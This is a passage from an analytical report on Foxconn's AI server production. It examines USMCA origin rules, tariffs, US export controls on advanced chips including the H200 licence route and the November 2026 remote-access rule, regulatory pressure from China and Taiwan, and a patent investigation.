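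Liu also has an interest in the argument, because Foxconn has factories in many countries and gains if governments want local supply. He chairs Taiwan's main electronics manufacturers' association, and *Foxconn chairman maps out Taiwan's global AI and manufacturing expansion strategy* (Tu, 2026) describes his plan for industrial parks abroad, where Taiwanese companies could build together. However, other industry leaders also called in September for less concentration of production in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan tech sector should shift to 'made with Taiwan' model* (2026).

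### How a server qualifies as Mexican

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) removes ordinary duties on goods that originate in the three countries. Most products qualify only if their foreign parts change tariff classification during manufacture or enough of their value comes from North America. But Article 2.10 lists servers among the goods that count as originating when they arrive from another member country, wherever their parts come from. A rack from Guadalajara can therefore qualify even if it contains Taiwanese accelerators and Chinese cables.

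The USMCA's zero duty is worth little by itself, because the ordinary US duty on servers is already zero. USMCA status matters when the United States imposes an extra tariff and exempts goods that qualify, as it did in March 2025 with its 25% emergency tariff on Mexico. The Supreme Court ended that tariff in February 2026, so the status now mainly protects against new ones. It doesn't remove the duties on Chinese goods, and US customs uses the substantial transformation test to decide which goods are Chinese. If workers in Mexico only install finished Chinese servers in a rack, customs could still treat the servers as Chinese.

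In September 2026 the United States was reportedly pressing Mexico for tighter rules of origin on AI hardware, to limit parts from outside North America, particularly China. *US-Mexico trade talks put AI servers in focus* (Lee, 2026) cites supply chain sources who said Mexico had begun consulting Taiwanese server makers about an acceptable compromise.

The effect on Foxconn depends on whether the rule limits all foreign parts or only Chinese ones. The USMCA often measures regional content as a share of the product's price:

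regional content = (price − value of non-originating materials) ÷ price

If a $100 server contains $80 of Taiwanese accelerators and, for illustration, $5 of Chinese parts, and everything else is North American, its regional content is 15%. Replacing the Chinese parts with Mexican ones would raise that to only 20%, while the agreement commonly requires 60% under this method. A general content rule would therefore disqualify almost any server with Taiwanese accelerators, even one with no Chinese parts.

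A limit on Chinese content would be much easier to meet. If Mexican replacement parts cost 30% more, they would add $1.50 to the cost of the server. Losing USMCA status could add $25 if the United States imposed a 25% tariff on servers that did not qualify. Foxconn would therefore have good reason to change suppliers, provided that Mexican suppliers could make enough parts.

### Chinese equipment and imported machinery

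A draft US ban on Chinese equipment in data centres could restrict Foxconn's choice of parts more severely than a tariff. The effect on Foxconn depends mainly on whether the final rule applies to components inside a rack or only to complete products from Chinese suppliers. If it covered components, racks from Houston and Guadalajara would face the same restriction, because the rule would apply to whatever the data centre installs.

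Trump's proclamation of 28 October 2026 on factory equipment tariffs, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (The White House, 2026), concerns the kinds of machines that Foxconn needs for its American plants. The humanoid robots Foxconn planned for Houston could also cost more if it imports them or their parts.

A duty on imported machinery applies once to each machine, while a duty on servers applies to every unit sold. At an illustrative rate of 25%, $100 million of imported machinery would cost an extra $25 million. If those machines helped build $5 billion of servers, the duty would add 0.5% to the cost of each server. That is much less than a 25% duty on the servers, but it is about a twelfth of Foxconn's gross margin. Foxconn would also have to pay it before selling any servers from the plant.

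## Export controls, sales to China and compliance concerns

Export controls limit where Foxconn can assemble its most advanced AI servers as well as which customers it can supply.

### Assembling controlled servers in mainland China

The US control list covers advanced AI chips under entry 3A090 and computers and boards that contain them under entry 4A090. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the bureau's guidance on Chinese-owned companies applies to both entries.

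If Foxconn assembled racks in Shenzhen for an American cloud company using processors from Taiwan, sending the processors to China would require a US export licence unless an exception applied. BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial, which means it normally refuses. Moving the processors later to another company's mainland plant could also need authorisation. Shipping the finished racks to the United States would not require a US export licence.

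BIS's *License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)* (2025) lets companies send controlled items to private manufacturers without an individual licence if the final customers are outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The manufacturer must also be outside those countries, according to Oracle's *New BIS License Type C74*, a guide for users of its trade software. The exception can therefore help a plant in Mexico but not one in Shenzhen.

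A temporary general licence has covered some work in China. *REVISION BIS LICENSE TYPE C65*, a notice for exporters, describes it as allowing certain shipments for assembly, inspection and testing by companies headquartered outside China and other listed countries. Hon Hai, as a Taiwanese company, would meet that condition. However, a licence that needs renewal is a weak basis for investing in a large production line. Mainland plants can still make cabinets, cables and most cooling parts, because these contain no controlled chips.

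FII's position is more complicated. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates a November 2023 rule that exporters need a licence to supply a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even at a site abroad. The foreign direct product rule also applies to such companies worldwide, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

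FII has its headquarters in Shenzhen, although its ultimate parent is in Taiwan. Having either a headquarters or an ultimate parent in China is enough to trigger the licence requirement, so a shipment to FII itself would probably need a licence wherever it went. A subsidiary with its own headquarters in Mexico might not need one, because its ultimate parent is Taiwanese. Whether shipments to FII's plant in Guadalajara need a new licence therefore depends on which company receives the chips and what licences it already holds.

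### From the 2022 controls to the November 2026 rule

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the controls on AI chips and the computers that contain them, and a temporary licence that allowed limited manufacturing in China of goods for use elsewhere. Nvidia then designed slower chips for Chinese buyers, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits to cover most of those. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set out a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The administration stopped sales of the H20, a still slower Nvidia chip, in April 2025, but allowed them again that summer. In January 2026 it created a way to license sales of the more powerful H200.

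The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It rescinds most of the 2025 system but keeps the manufacturing exception, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced AI chips and servers going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States.

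The rule also covers remote use. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting around the controls by renting computing power from data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. That threshold equals 300 of the processors in Nvidia's GB200 racks, at 40,000 TPP each, or just over four racks. With Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin processors, it equals little more than one rack.

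Foxconn may not know who will rent time on a rack, even though it knows who ordered it. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by ignoring warning signs. Foxconn therefore has reason to ask about the operator's customers when it ships a rack from Taiwan or Mexico to a data centre in a third country, even if it ships on behalf of a customer that owns the chips.

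The rule appears to have disrupted orders quickly. Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that their Nvidia servers would not arrive, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. In the short term, Foxconn could probably replace any orders it lost this way, because customers have booked its capacity well ahead.

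The rules treat these shipments differently:

| Shipment | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GB200 processors from Taiwan to a mainland factory, for a customer elsewhere | Licence normally refused, unless a temporary licence applies |
| GB200 rack to a customer in China | Licence normally refused |
| H200 server from Taiwan or Mexico directly to China | Licence normally refused |
| H200 server from the United States to China, after testing | BIS decides case by case |
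| GB200 rack from Taiwan to a Malaysian buyer | Licence needed since 19 November |
| GB200 rack from Mexico to the United States | No US export licence needed |

### The licence route for the H200

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the processors in Foxconn's newest racks are far too powerful to do so.

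The goods must also leave from the United States. Applications to send the same chips to China from another country still face a presumption of denial (Covington, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). An H200 server that Foxconn built in Taiwan would therefore have to go to the United States first to reach a Chinese customer by this route.

The exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from US customers or take foundry capacity away from chips meant for them. The total computing power of a product exported to China must not exceed half of the total shipped to US customers since sales of that product began. If US customers had received one million H200s by the date of the application, exports to China could reach 500,000. US demand has largely moved to newer processors, so this ceiling will probably rise slowly.

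The exporter must also certify that the chips are not for military use, describe the Chinese buyer's physical security and customer screening, and list any remote users in China and seven other places. A buyer that rents out computing power must not give prohibited military users remote access to the chips or to algorithms trained on them.

Before export, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must check that the chips match the specifications in the application. The laboratory can test a representative sample, but the whole shipment, including the untested chips, must leave from the United States.

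Foxconn might prefer to send tested H200 modules to China and install them in servers there, but applications for transfers within China also face a presumption of denial. The exporter would probably have to describe the assembly work and the final customer in its original application, and BIS would have to approve both.

### The duty on the way to China

White & Case links the chip tariff on H200s that arrive for testing to Trump's earlier statement that the government should receive 25% of these sales. Collecting the money as an import duty may also avoid violating the US Constitution's ban on export taxes.

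If a complete H200 server has a declared value of $300,000, the duty is:

$300,000 × 25% = $75,000

The importer cannot recover the duty when the server leaves for China, because the proclamation rules out drawback. The server therefore costs $375,000 before testing and the second journey. The importer also cannot avoid the duty by testing the server in a foreign trade zone, because BIS requires the test to take place in US customs territory and a zone counts as outside that territory for duty purposes.

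A loose module and a complete server face the same rate, but under the annex in the Federal Register it applies to the full value of whichever one the importer brings in. If the module with the accelerators accounts for $240,000 of the server's value, importing it alone would cost $60,000 in duty, $15,000 less than importing the whole server. This gives the exporter a reason to send only modules through the United States, provided the licence allows someone to finish the servers in China.

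### Sales so far and Beijing's limits

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers were receiving US licences by then, but deliveries remained negligible.

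Beijing also controls what enters the country. In August it approved the first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licences. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US was understood to have licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

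US rules make it difficult for Chinese companies to use large numbers of chips abroad. BIS's January policy keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, and the November rule restricts renting capacity from other operators. A group of 100,000 H200s has nearly 1.6 billion TPP, about 130 times the new threshold for remote use. Whether Chinese companies can use chips abroad on this scale therefore depends on the terms of individual licences.

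Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, rose in the autumn. They came to $2.4 billion in its latest quarter, about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue it reported. In November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the chips to China and had left Chinese data centre revenue out of its forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

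Foxconn and FII have not been shown to have built servers for these buyers. Foxconn's experience with Nvidia servers makes it a plausible supplier, but several other companies assemble servers with the same modules. Even if Foxconn was the supplier, the business would have been small for it. If chips made up 80% of each server's value, $2.4 billion of chips would have gone into servers worth $3 billion. If Foxconn had built all of them and included their full value in its sales, they would have equaled about 3% of its quarterly revenue.

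Kessler defended the policy, arguing that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to a BIS statement. James thought the sales had come too late because Chinese chips had already taken over much of the market. If that continues, Foxconn would need to build servers with Chinese accelerators to win much AI business in China.

Huawei, the most prominent Chinese maker of AI chips, would be a risky partner. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably designed or produced them with US technology without authorisation. An assembler that handles such chips could also violate the controls.

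### Foxconn's statements and pressure from Beijing and Taipei

In June 2023, well before the 2025 tariffs, Liu told the BBC that Foxconn had moved some production lines for products related to national security from China to Mexico and Vietnam. The BBC took this to mean servers. The remark suggests that security concerns influenced where Foxconn built servers, but it does not show whether the lines made controlled AI servers or how much the export rules contributed to the decision.

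Foxconn's results do not show how much it depends on Chinese buyers of export-controlled servers. Its large workforce in China is poor evidence of large AI server sales there, because the servers it builds in China may be for foreign customers.

Foxconn's workforce and factories in China give the Chinese authorities ways to put pressure on the company. In October 2023 the state-run *Global Times* reported that tax officials had inspected Foxconn companies in Guangdong and Jiangsu and that other officials had examined its land use in Henan and Hubei. Foxconn said it would cooperate and that obeying the law was a basic principle of its operations. Its founder, Terry Gou, was running for president of Taiwan at the time, and many observers suspected a political motive. But such inspections can also be routine, and the timing alone does not prove that these were political.

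In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Foxconn had told hundreds of Chinese engineers and technicians to leave its iPhone plants in India. Chinese officials had earlier encouraged local governments and regulators to limit transfers of technology and equipment to India and South-East Asia. The case concerned phones, but similar restrictions could slow a new server plant if Foxconn needed Chinese specialists or machines to start production.

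Taiwan also restricts Foxconn's exports and investments. Taiwanese companies need a permit to export strategic high-technology goods to listed foreign organisations, and in June 2025 the government added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the list. Foxconn could need permission from both the US and Taiwanese governments for the same shipment. Taiwan also reviews its companies' investments in mainland China and has already penalised Foxconn under this requirement.

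### Compliance cases and enforcement risk

Taiwan's economics ministry fined Foxconn NT$10 million (about $330,000) in January 2023 over FII's investment in Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese chip group. Foxconn had disclosed the 5.38 billion yuan (about $800 million) investment in July 2022 without first getting the Taiwanese government's approval. That December, Foxconn announced that FII's subsidiary would sell the stake, saying it wanted to avoid the uncertainty of further delays.

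This breached Taiwan's investment rules and is not evidence that Foxconn violated US controls on AI servers. It does show that FII's transactions inside China can create legal trouble for its parent in Taiwan. The fine was small, but Foxconn also had to give up the investment.

Taiwanese prosecutors reportedly indicted Nvidia employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*). The case is not evidence against Foxconn, but it shows that employees can face prosecution in Taiwan as well as in the United States.

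US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction for an export control violation. The penalty on a $3 million rack could reach $6 million, more than thirty times the $180,000 gross profit Foxconn would make at its average margin of about 6%. BIS can also bar a company from handling controlled US technology, which would be far more damaging to a business built around Nvidia's processors.

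Political scrutiny will probably increase in 2027. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and are already investigating Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers and the administration's licensing of those sales, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*. Investigators could ask assemblers for shipping records, even if the assemblers are not under suspicion.

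### The patent investigation of server power parts

Foxconn is also one of 20 companies in a US patent investigation of AI server power systems. The case does not concern export controls or tariffs. The US International Trade Commission opened it in October 2026 after a complaint by Vicor, an American maker of power chips (Constantin, 2026, *US probes Foxconn, Luxshare and 18 others over AI server power patents*). Vicor says the companies infringe its patent on systems that power advanced chips from directly below.

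Vicor wants the commission to bar the products from the United States and order the companies to stop selling them there. The commission has not ruled on the claims, and an import ban could take effect only after a full hearing and a final decision. If Vicor wins, the effect on Foxconn will depend on which of its servers use the disputed design and how easily it can replace the power parts.
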